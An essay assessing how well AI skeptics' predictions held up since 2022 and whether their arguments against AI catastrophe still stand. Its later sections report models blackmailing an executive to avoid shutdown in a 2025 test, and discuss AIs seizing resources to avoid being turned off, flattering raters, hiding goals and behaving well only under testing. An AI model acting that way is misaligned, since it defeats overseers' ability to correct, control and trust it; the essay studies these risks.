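The interview also contains a clear example of a failure that didn't last. For 25 years Pinker had opened his introductory psychology course by showing that the best AI lacked common sense, and he had feared that ChatGPT would make this demonstration obsolete. He asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. ChatGPT replied that the question didn't specify. Pinker concluded that it didn't understand that people live for continuous stretches of time, because its training text had never spelled this out. He reported the answer accurately, but his explanation implied that the problem would persist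 until someone wrote the missing sentence. Later models answer such questions easily.

Other remarks have held up. Pinker expected human feedback to make absurd mistakes rarer without eliminating them. He also said that we will "probably always" have devices that beat people at some things and not at others. That is still true, but the prediction has no end date, so no one can ever fully confirm it.

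He had also changed his mind about how useful language models were for writing. In the summer 2022 essay he said that nobody was using GPT-3 to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake one, and that this was because it could not represent intentions. Eight months later he told the Harvard Gazette that a language model could doubtless produce many kinds of boilerplate as easily as a person could, and that this might save people from paying a lawyer to write a will.

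### Did scaling fix the blunders?

Pinker's doubt in 2022 was about scaled-up GPTs, and today's systems differ from those in more than size. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes some of the improvement to reasoning models, which can double-check their work. The post still describes them as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). A commenter on the discussion site frontpage goes further, saying that a model working with ordinary programs that run code and check results is exactly the kind of hybrid Marcus has long wanted.

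In his 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus described deep learning as one tool among many and said human-level AI would need many more techniques. If the commenter is right, Marcus was partly right about the techniques needed. He was less right about the timing, since he thought seven years might well be too short to invent the missing tools and get them working together.

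This defence helps him much less with his task lists, because they are about what AI will be able to do by any method.

### Marcus's lists

Marcus wrote the open letter in response to Elon Musk's prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as flexible and resourceful as a person, would arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He named five tasks that AI "will not be able to" do in 2029, and said he would lose if AI managed three of them. Musk didn't reply, but other people raised the stake to $500,000. In June 2024 Marcus added the condition that a single system must do all three. This may make little difference, because one general-purpose model can already work on novels, code and proofs.

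At the end of 2024, Marcus offered another bet, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted it. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, none of them physical and four of them carried over from 2022 with some changes. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, using about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges will decide.

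| Task | List | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the plot of an unseen film | Both | Open; the 2024 version also requires knowing when to laugh and inventing nothing |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Both | Probably met, unless "reliably" means almost never wrong |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no made-up facts | 2024 | Open; models still make things up |
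| Pick up almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 | Not shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs that invent no cases | 2024 | Open; software can check that a case exists, but one invented case is a failure |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Both | Close, but not reliably free of bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | 2024 | Not shown |
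| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | 2024 | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | 2024 | Arguably met, if mathematics counts |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Both | Met in substance |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2022 | Not met |

The clearest miss is the task about mathematical proofs. AI systems have now proved famous open problems, and a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, has accepted versions of some of these proofs. The bet's own test is stricter in one way, since the AI must convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas and get all 20 right. It is easier in another, because those proofs may rely only on results that are already in computer-checked libraries or close to them. Even without that test, the existing proofs show that AI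 already has the ability Marcus said it wouldn't have in 2029.

The case that a model has completed the Nobel-calibre task also comes from mathematics. Alexander writes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The achievement is hard to dismiss as too small, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize and the judges might not call the solution "paradigm-shifting".

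It is harder to say whether the skeptics were wrong about long programming jobs. The best models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they don't do so reliably. Few human programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug, though, so whether AI has failed this task depends on whether the judges hold it to a standard that most people don't meet.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. That was too low by December, when AI had done one task in substance, probably done another, arguably done a third, and come close on the programming task.

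Marcus could still win the bet. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks. But Marcus would win even if AI managed seven of the ten tasks, so a win wouldn't show that he had been right about what AI can do. We also can't infer much about his confidence from the odds. Brundage would pay $20,000 if he lost, and Marcus would pay $2,000, so the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning, and for Marcus if he thinks Brundage's chance is below 91%.

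Marcus is more likely to lose on his 2022 list. AI has in substance done the proofs task and probably the novel one, and doing the film or code task would bring the total to three. He could lose well before 2029, but he can't win until the deadline. The same is true of any forecast that something won't happen by a set date, so an early count of such forecasts will include some final misses but no final hits.

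Marcus has also made broader claims with no dates. He has said since 2022 that deep learning is "hitting a wall", which was wrong as a description of the years that followed. His Twitter profile once boasted that he had warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out. According to the LessWrong post, it will at some point, but it clearly hasn't yet. In February 2025 Marcus wrote in *Fortune* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. That was true, but it is a much weaker claim, because a technology can fall short of AGI and still be improving quickly.

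### Chomsky and the limits of explanation

In 2023 Chomsky co-wrote an opinion article in the *New York Times* that criticised ChatGPT. After Marcus defended the article in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Chomsky emailed him a short version of the argument. He compared language models to a theory of physics that describes both possible and impossible events and can't tell them apart, which would contribute nothing to physics. He says the models work as well, or as badly, for languages that humans can't acquire as for those they can, so we can learn nothing from them about how people acquire language. He calls the flaw "a matter of principle, irremediable", and argues that if the models get better at real languages, they will also get better at impossible ones, making the flaw more obvious.

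No achievement by a language model could count against Chomsky, so the progress since 2023 is neither a miss nor a hit for him. But one of his premises is testable. Researchers could train models on invented languages that break the rules of human grammar and see whether the models learn them as easily as real ones. If they didn't, that would undermine his argument. Like Chomsky's argument, Bender's complaint that people have no theory of how the models get their answers is mostly about explanation.

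Marcus's argument in the same article is closer to a forecast. He says that a correct answer doesn't show how a system got it. His evidence includes Minerva, a language model that could do two-digit arithmetic but failed completely at multiplying four-digit numbers. This suggested to Marcus that the model was matching stored examples without understanding multiplication. But if failing with longer numbers is evidence that a model doesn't understand multiplication, succeeding with them must be at least weak evidence that it does.

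Hinton objected to drawing such large conclusions from mistakes. Someone had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, and it said four. Hinton asked a young man with a learning disability the same question, and he also said four. Hinton then asked whether anyone would conclude that this man understands nothing. Marcus replied that people understand some things and not others, but that this doesn't show what is going on inside a language model.

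### What the skeptics got right

Marcus and Pinker both said that language models make things up, and the models still do. In 2023 Pinker mentioned a ChatGPT answer that the United States had had four female presidents. In September 2026 Marcus listed things that people can usually do and machines still struggle with, starting with not making things up. He gave no measurement of how often this happens, which matters because a fault can persist and still become much rarer.

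The skeptics have also been right to doubt the industry's promises. In 2022 Marcus guaranteed that Tesla wouldn't ship a car that could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, that year or the next, and it didn't. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and he would have won. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, and only one came true. The misses include Musk's forecast, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

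Five predictions are a small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are probably less accurate than average. A promise fulfilled a year late can still be a good guide to where the technology is heading.

It also takes less skill to reject an extreme forecast than to make a good one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a correct answer multiplied the odds that someone is a good judge by 1.6. If the question is so easy that good judges get it right 95% of the time and poor judges 90%, a correct answer multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. Betting against Musk's timetable was closer to answering an easy question. Whether bigger models would stop making elementary mistakes was a harder question in 2022, and the skeptics, who doubted it, did worse on that one.

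### The trouble with quoting

A skeptic's critics and defenders each quote the predictions that best support their side. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus says that nearly all the predictions he has made about the limits of neural networks since 2001 have held true. Alexander sometimes claims a win before the result is final. Scene Wiki lists his post "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months" and a later one, "Now I Really Won That AI Bet".

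Marcus has written so much that quotations can support almost any verdict on his record. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the blogger davegoldblatt (2026) counted 2,218 testable claims in 474 posts by Marcus since May 2022. If 80% of those claims were right, a critic could still fill a long article with the roughly 440 that were wrong, and a defender could do the same with the correct ones if only 20% were right.

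A fairer method is to score every claim, which davegoldblatt tried to do with Marcus's posts. Claude and ChatGPT each analysed the posts, and a further step reconciled their results. The published figures come from Claude, which judged each claim as of March 2026. By Claude's ratings, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and his specific, technical claims did best. On frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that Claude rated 57% of the 120 claims about models making things up as supported, and 41% of the 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted.

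These figures are weak evidence. No human checked the verdicts, and Claude stored no reasons or sources for them, so nobody can see why it marked a claim as supported. davegoldblatt accepted this criticism and admitted that asking a language model to score claims about language models is circular. Another commenter pointed out that many of the supported claims are banal or just opinions. One supported claim is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand.

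The bubble claims are about money, and a company can lose a fortune on a very capable model. Their ratings also depend heavily on the date of scoring. In November 2026, eight months after Claude gave its verdicts, Marcus (2026) reported a sharp fall in the markets and wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". One fall doesn't show that the bubble has popped, but a judge might have rated the same claims differently that week.

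Counting every claim equally also lets trivial truths outweigh important mistakes. davegoldblatt called Marcus's overall accuracy "a distraction" and said the evidence most strongly contradicts his claims that deep learning is hitting a wall, which Marcus made increasingly often as contrary evidence accumulated. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains and giving less credit for a true claim when it supports a false one. Marcus would then get less credit for saying that models make things up when he used that to argue that deep learning had hit a wall.

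## Do their dismissals of catastrophe rest on the claims that failed?

At least two of the skeptics' doubts about AI have failed: Pinker's about the elementary mistakes of larger models and Marcus's about checkable proofs. These failures weaken an argument against catastrophe only if it relied on one of those doubts. One way to check is to suppose that AI becomes as capable as the most worried people expect and see whether the argument still gives any reason for calm.

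Some dismissals of catastrophe assume only a very weak limit on AI, such as that no machine will ever become all-powerful. Nothing that has happened since 2022 counts against that assumption. A dismissal that relied on language models always failing at arithmetic would already be refuted.

### What Pinker and Alexander disagree about

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later, saying that such debates reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy and reward zingers, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view of the doom scenarios, starting with the paperclip maximiser. In that thought experiment, a superintelligent machine is told to make as many paperclips as it can, and it uses everything as raw material, including us. Alexander answered on 6 October that he thought Pinker's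 public writing on AI was dishonourable, then replied to his arguments. Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November.

Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to each man, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) notes that both think the technology is dangerous and want it regulated. She writes that their quarrel is over the nature of the machine. Pinker set out most of his side of that quarrel in *Enlightenment Now*, four years before he and Alexander argued about GPT-3.

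### Intelligence as a set of mechanisms

In that book, Pinker warned against treating intelligence as a miraculous elixir that can solve any problem. He prefers to think of it as a set of mechanisms, which still have to learn by observation and experiment. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) connects this view to his research on regular and irregular verbs. In Pinker's theory, English speakers make "walked" by applying a rule but retrieve "sang" from memory, so even the past tense takes two mechanisms.

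Alexander says his argument depends very little on what "intelligence" means. He says GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, GPT-9 will be smarter still, and at some point the models will be smarter than people. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for where, so there is no reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability.

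He also has evidence that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g* and Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. He says it also holds across generations of AI, because the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

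The commentator Richard Hanania shares many of Pinker's doubts about AI doom. He suggested to Pinker by email that defending *g*, the general factor of intelligence, against ridiculous objections has helped lead people to imagine a single scale of intelligence with a place for every species and for machines.

Abilities can improve together without being a single ability. As a town gets richer, its hospitals and restaurants both tend to improve, even though surgery and cooking are different skills. Similarly, the early GPT models each had more data and computing power than the one before, which could have improved many separate mechanisms at once. Either explanation would support Alexander's forecast, because if the abilities have been rising together, whatever the reason, the next model will probably be better at most things.

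It is unclear whether language models will gain the abilities needed to defeat humanity. A model could improve on every test researchers give it and still be unable to run a chip factory. But if intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms, as Pinker describes it, a machine might need only a few of them to be dangerous. A machine that was superb at designing viruses would be alarming even if it lacked many other human abilities.

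The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. Its paper *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) makes a similar case to Alexander's, arguing that AI has no ceiling at the human level. It points out that in the board game Go, AI took a year to go from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

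Go is unusually easy for a program to learn, though, because it can play itself millions of times and get the result of each game immediately. Pinker's point about observation and experiment applies to subjects where answers come slowly. This year's most famous AI results fit his point quite well. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that Alexander mentions and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* were both in mathematics, where researchers don't have to build a laboratory or wait for patients to recover.

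The need for experiments would slow an AI down but wouldn't necessarily stop it. Much of what an attacker would want to know about germs or computer networks is already published, and an AI could pay people to do the laboratory work.

This argument is the closest of Pinker's to his failed forecasts. In 2022 he doubted that bigger models would stop blundering, because he thought they lacked a mechanism, a world model. His general view that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms doesn't imply that forecast, since someone could hold it and still expect training to produce the missing ones. But the view did lead Pinker to a wrong answer, so it deserves less trust as a guide to what AI won't be able to do. It remains a good reason to think that no AI will know everything.

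Williams counts Pinker among the "responsible" skeptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that superintelligence is about to transform the world. He is broadly sympathetic to them, but he thinks that none of their arguments is decisive and that they show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect. Slower change would make a catastrophe easier to prevent, because people would have more time to notice and fix problems, but it wouldn't rule one out.

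Alexander accuses Pinker of being stubborn about his predictions, but Pinker had already conceded part of this in 2022, when he wrote that the new models had refuted his intuitions. Pinker's November essay opens with a section called "Really? Really?", which Alexander had said he wanted to ask Pinker on stage after each sentence of Pinker's own writing. A complete answer to the charge would explain whether thinking of intelligence as a set of mechanisms led to Pinker's bad forecasts, and what that view predicts now. His other arguments don't depend on that answer.

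### Why would a machine want power?

In his argument about motives, Pinker grants for the sake of argument what the capability skeptics deny, that we could build superhumanly intelligent robots. He asks in *Enlightenment Now* why they would want to enslave us. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He argues that people often want to dominate rivals and amass resources because our intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is inherently competitive. A machine that didn't evolve that way needn't share those desires. He adds, half joking, that women are a highly advanced intelligence without this defect.

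This argument doesn't depend on the one about mechanisms. It would be just as strong if intelligence were a single quantity and machines had ten times as much of it as we do. It never relied on GPT-3's trouble counting trophies, so the success of later models at that task doesn't weaken it. When Pinker appeared on Shermer's podcast in November 2026, one of the questions was still whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

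Many people who fear AI agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis and uses it in his own case for worry, because if a clever machine could have any goal, we can't count on it to have a kind one. They also think instrumental convergence could lead a system to seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Suppose a company tells an AI to keep its website online whatever happens. The AI would have reason to take control of spare servers and to make sure nobody turns it off, even though it has no ambition in the human sense.

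The strength of this reply depends on what kind of goals AI systems have. A program that answers a question and then stops gains nothing from spare servers, but one that works for months toward an open-ended result might gain a lot. Bensinger and colleagues think that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. Companies have a reason to build systems that pursue goals, since customers will pay more for a machine that finishes a long job than for one that needs constant instructions.

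It is harder to say how likely the goals are to be wrong. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend. For example, if developers reward a model for satisfying customers, and measure satisfaction by ratings, the model may learn to pursue high ratings, including by flattery or fraud.

The success of scaling does affect Pinker's argument here, but only indirectly. If engineers had made capable AI by writing out its knowledge and goals, they could have left out any desire for power. Instead, they succeeded by training huge networks, and nobody writes goals directly into such a network. Training resembles natural selection in that it favours whatever improves the score, but it doesn't involve a struggle for mates or territory, so it needn't produce conquerors. Still, developers can't rule out dangerous goals just by deciding not to include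 them.

Experiments can now test part of this dispute. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm, and some of them blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the result is weak evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use. The models may also have been imitating schemers described in their training text. But the test showed that a system can act to preserve itself without having evolved to do so.

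Pinker may be wrong about motives, but none of these replies depends on his having been wrong about GPT-4. His argument matters more than it used to, because AI that could barely add up trophies couldn't do much to pursue a bad goal. As AI becomes more capable, the case against worrying depends more on what goals the systems will have and whether people can control them.

### The brilliant machine that misreads its orders

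In many cautionary tales about AI, a machine takes an instruction too literally. It floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, or puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. Swoboda and colleagues compare the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

Pinker argues that these stories are incoherent. They require a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand a simple request, and makers brilliant enough to build it but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He considers the ability to understand what a speaker means, and to balance conflicting goals, to be part of intelligence.

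Pinker's claim about the machine depends on AI being capable. In 2022, he thought GPT-3 couldn't represent intentions. If someone asks a current model how to rid a house of mice, it will almost certainly suggest methods that leave the house intact, without being told to. Progress in language models has made his argument about AI risk more plausible because his doubts about those models were wrong.

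The best reply is that a machine could understand what we want and not care. Pinker gave a good example in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He knew that natural selection favours people who pass on their genes, but he had chosen not to have children, and he wrote that if his genes didn't like it, they could go jump in the lake. A machine could regard its designers' wishes in the same way. Better comprehension wouldn't solve this problem and might help the machine hide its real goals.

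So Pinker has a good argument against the paperclip story if the machine is supposed to have misunderstood its instructions. He has a weaker one if the machine understood them, picked up a different goal in training and hid it. In the "AI 2027" scenario, which Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before it turns on people. (Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend.)

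Pinker's claim about the people is mainly about institutions. He says engineers develop a technology in stages and test it before they rely on it. A psychologist who has written at length about history may be able to judge this as well as a programmer can. But the claim depends partly on AI staying limited. A test is useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards, and a capable enough system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. People also have more reason to hand over control as a system gets better, because checking every decision would waste much of the time it saves.

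According to Robbins, Pinker thinks AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity protects us against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power. Doubts about what machines can do still lend Pinker's argument some support. To keep running after killing everyone, an AI would need to operate mines, power stations and chip factories by itself, and robots still can't cook competently in any kitchen. This protection will weaken as robots improve. It also doesn't stop people from using AI to make weapons, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus doesn't need the AI to keep running.

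### Long chains of assumptions

In the message reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker also complains that people who fear AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Robbins quotes him calling Alexander's estimate, a 25 to 30% chance that AI kills everyone, "moods with decimal points".

Long chains of uncertain assumptions have small overall probabilities. If each of five steps has a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is about 3%. But some assumptions about AI concern what it will be able to do, and progress has made many of those more likely, which raises the overall chance.

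The calculation also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as weapons. The case for calm has its own assumptions, including that every leading company will test its systems properly even when a competitor is about to overtake it.

Williams describes a related reason for doubt: crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a sensible place to start, but the skeptics' record bears on it because a person's sense of what is crazy may be unreliable. In 2022, plenty of people would have called it crazy to expect a computer to prove the Riemann hypothesis within four years.

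### Mitchell and common sense

Mitchell debated existential risk in Toronto in June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. She and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued against Yoshua Bengio, also an AI researcher, and the physicist Max Tegmark. About two thirds of the audience agreed before the debate that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and slightly fewer agreed afterward. Mitchell criticized the scenario in which an AI asked to fix climate change decides to kill off the humans who cause it. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but has no common-sense understanding of them.

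Like Pinker's argument about misread orders, this assumes a capable machine, so it doesn't count against the argument that language models now have more common sense than Mitchell expected. But in a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she went further and said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". That is a much stronger claim, because it's possible to understand someone's values without sharing them, as swindlers often do with their victims.

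Mitchell has a reason to connect her view of AI risk to her view of language models. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she doubted that intelligence can be separated from the emotions, values and bodily experience that accompany it in people. If she is right, a machine can't become intelligent enough to be dangerous without also acquiring something like human values. Such a machine could still be dangerous, since people with human values sometimes commit massacres.

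Her view of current AI also makes the connection harder to defend. She argues in Quanta Magazine's 2026 podcast that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do, and she calls it an alien intelligence. The less a machine's abilities depend on thinking like a human, the less reason there is to expect it to care about what humans care about. A system that can prove difficult theorems but lacks some common sense would be evidence that a machine can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people, and it could likewise have intelligence without concern for others.

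Another part of Mitchell's case probably does depend on AI staying limited. In the 2024 interview she called it "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would get out of control and destroy humanity. The progress since then should have raised her estimate of the risk if she thought so partly because superintelligence was a long way off, but not if her only reason was that a superintelligence would care about us. She stated the second reason, but her doubts about whether current systems understand anything suggest that she had both.

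Her interviews in 2026 have dealt more with AI's abilities than with its dangers, so it isn't clear whether she still holds this view. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, for instance, she and Benjamin Riley (2026) discussed a test of AI that they both used to like and now have mixed feelings about.

Mitchell also says that focusing on existential threats takes attention away from things that matter more now. Swoboda and colleagues examine a common version of this complaint, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. Mitchell's argument is about priorities, and it would apply even to a fairly likely catastrophe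 if nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter, who supervised Mitchell's doctorate, is an example of someone whose view of risk does depend on a claim about ability. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and the program's answer was October 2016. Another answer was that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

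A year later he told a podcast interviewer that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard, and he compared his feelings to terror of an approaching tsunami. He expected something far more intelligent than us to eclipse humanity, and thought it might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He said it was conceivable, though not clear, that AI would destroy us. He had changed his mind about where the technology was heading, but he still found fault with some of its writing. That summer he harshly criticized in *The Atlantic* an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

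Hofstadter was afraid of AI before he changed his mind. Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with a meeting at Google in 2014, where he told engineers that he was terrified. He feared then that creativity, music and humour would turn out to be easy to mechanise, and wasn't worried about killer robots. He could live with this fear until he stopped believing that machines were nowhere near human thought.

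He had described what would frighten him long before it seemed to be happening, which is good evidence that his view of the danger rested on his belief about what AI could do. Without that history, we might suspect that a public mistake had shaken him and made him more pessimistic about everything. A reader could also ask other skeptics what they would think about the danger if AI became much more capable than they expect.

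We can't tell from Hofstadter's case alone how common his reaction is. Pinker also admitted that the models surprised him, but he kept dismissing most doom scenarios. Famous people who dramatically change their minds get more attention than those who don't. Even if every skeptic reacted as Hofstadter did, their fear could still be an overreaction. His main fear, that machines will surpass us, also isn't the same as a prediction that they will kill us.

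### Which dismissals lose support

The table shows how much each argument depends on AI staying limited and how progress since 2022 affects it. The last column covers only that effect, so an unaffected argument may still be a bad one.

| Argument | Does it need AI to stay limited? | Effect of progress since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a set of mechanisms, not a quantity (Pinker) | Only when used to predict what AI won't do | Weaker as a forecast, still good against all-knowing machines |
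| Knowledge needs observation and experiment (Pinker) | No | Little changed |
| Intelligence brings no wish for power (Pinker) | No | Little changed, but more now depends on it |
| A brilliant machine wouldn't misread its orders (Pinker) | No, it needs a capable AI | Stronger |
| People would test AI and keep control of it (Pinker) | Partly | Somewhat weaker |
| The case for doom has too many assumptions (Pinker) | Partly | Somewhat weaker |
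| Superintelligence is too remote to worry about (probably part of Mitchell's view) | Yes | Weaker |
| A superintelligence would care about our values (Mitchell) | No | Little changed |
| Machines are nowhere near human thought (Hofstadter until 2023) | Yes | Abandoned by Hofstadter himself |

The failure of these claims therefore counts most against the view that AI will never be capable enough to threaten us, or won't be for a very long time. It counts much less against Pinker's view that a capable AI needn't want power, or Mitchell's view that it would share our values. Someone who rejects those two views needs a different objection, such as that training can produce goals nobody intended, or that a machine can understand us without caring what happens to us.

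## Does accuracy about near-term AI go with any view of long-run risk?

Nobody has measured whether accuracy about near-term AI carries over to long-run risk for Pinker, Marcus or any of the other skeptics. The closest substitute is a group of people who, in 2022, gave probabilities for what AI would do within a few years and for whether it would wipe us out by 2100. Researchers can now score the near-term forecasts and see whether the people who did well share a view about extinction.

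### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly about world events. The rest were experts on particular threats, such as AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

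Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, explained their reasoning in writing, and revised both in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other forecasters' answers and score higher the closer they get.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. These figures come from 88 superforecasters but only about 30 AI experts.

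The experts were also more worried about other threats, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

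The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. Commenters on the announcement quoted the full report as saying that 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world.

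The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. Another reader pointed to a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

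### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). In July 2025, AI systems achieved the fourth, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

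| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. If we treat the four as yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

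The experts still did better on all four. They gave each result 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' expectations by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same burst of progress in language models, and two involve competition mathematics. If they are effectively one result, the evidence favours the experts by only 2 or 3 to 1.

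On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. Experts in the two fields may think differently, but on these questions both groups of experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

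Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ.) Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Why didn't individual accuracy matter?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants' accuracy with their beliefs about various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. As a group, the superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did and also saw less danger in it. A critic of Pinker might take this as confirmation that people who misjudge AI's progress misjudge its risks, but individuals' accuracy had little relation to how worried they were.

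The two findings can both be true partly because the accuracy scores covered every subject. The superforecasters' extra penalty on the four AI results adds up to about 0.94, or 0.025 per question across all 38 questions. Doing about 0.03 better on each of the other 34 would cancel it, though the institute's own scoring may differ from this simple version. Someone could be badly wrong about language models and still get a good overall score by being right about nuclear weapons and hydrogen.

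The institute's summary gives no correlation for accuracy on the AI questions alone, the number a critic of the skeptics would most want. Even that number would be unreliable, because a few related questions aren't enough to distinguish good judges of AI from people who happened to expect fast progress that year.

A pattern is also hard to find because nearly everyone in the tournament was a fairly good forecaster. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. A score based on 38 questions also depends a lot on luck, which obscures real correlations. Suppose that skill had a true correlation of 0.3 with some belief about risk, and that three quarters of the variation in scores was luck. We would then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest that would be statistically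 significant with 169 people.

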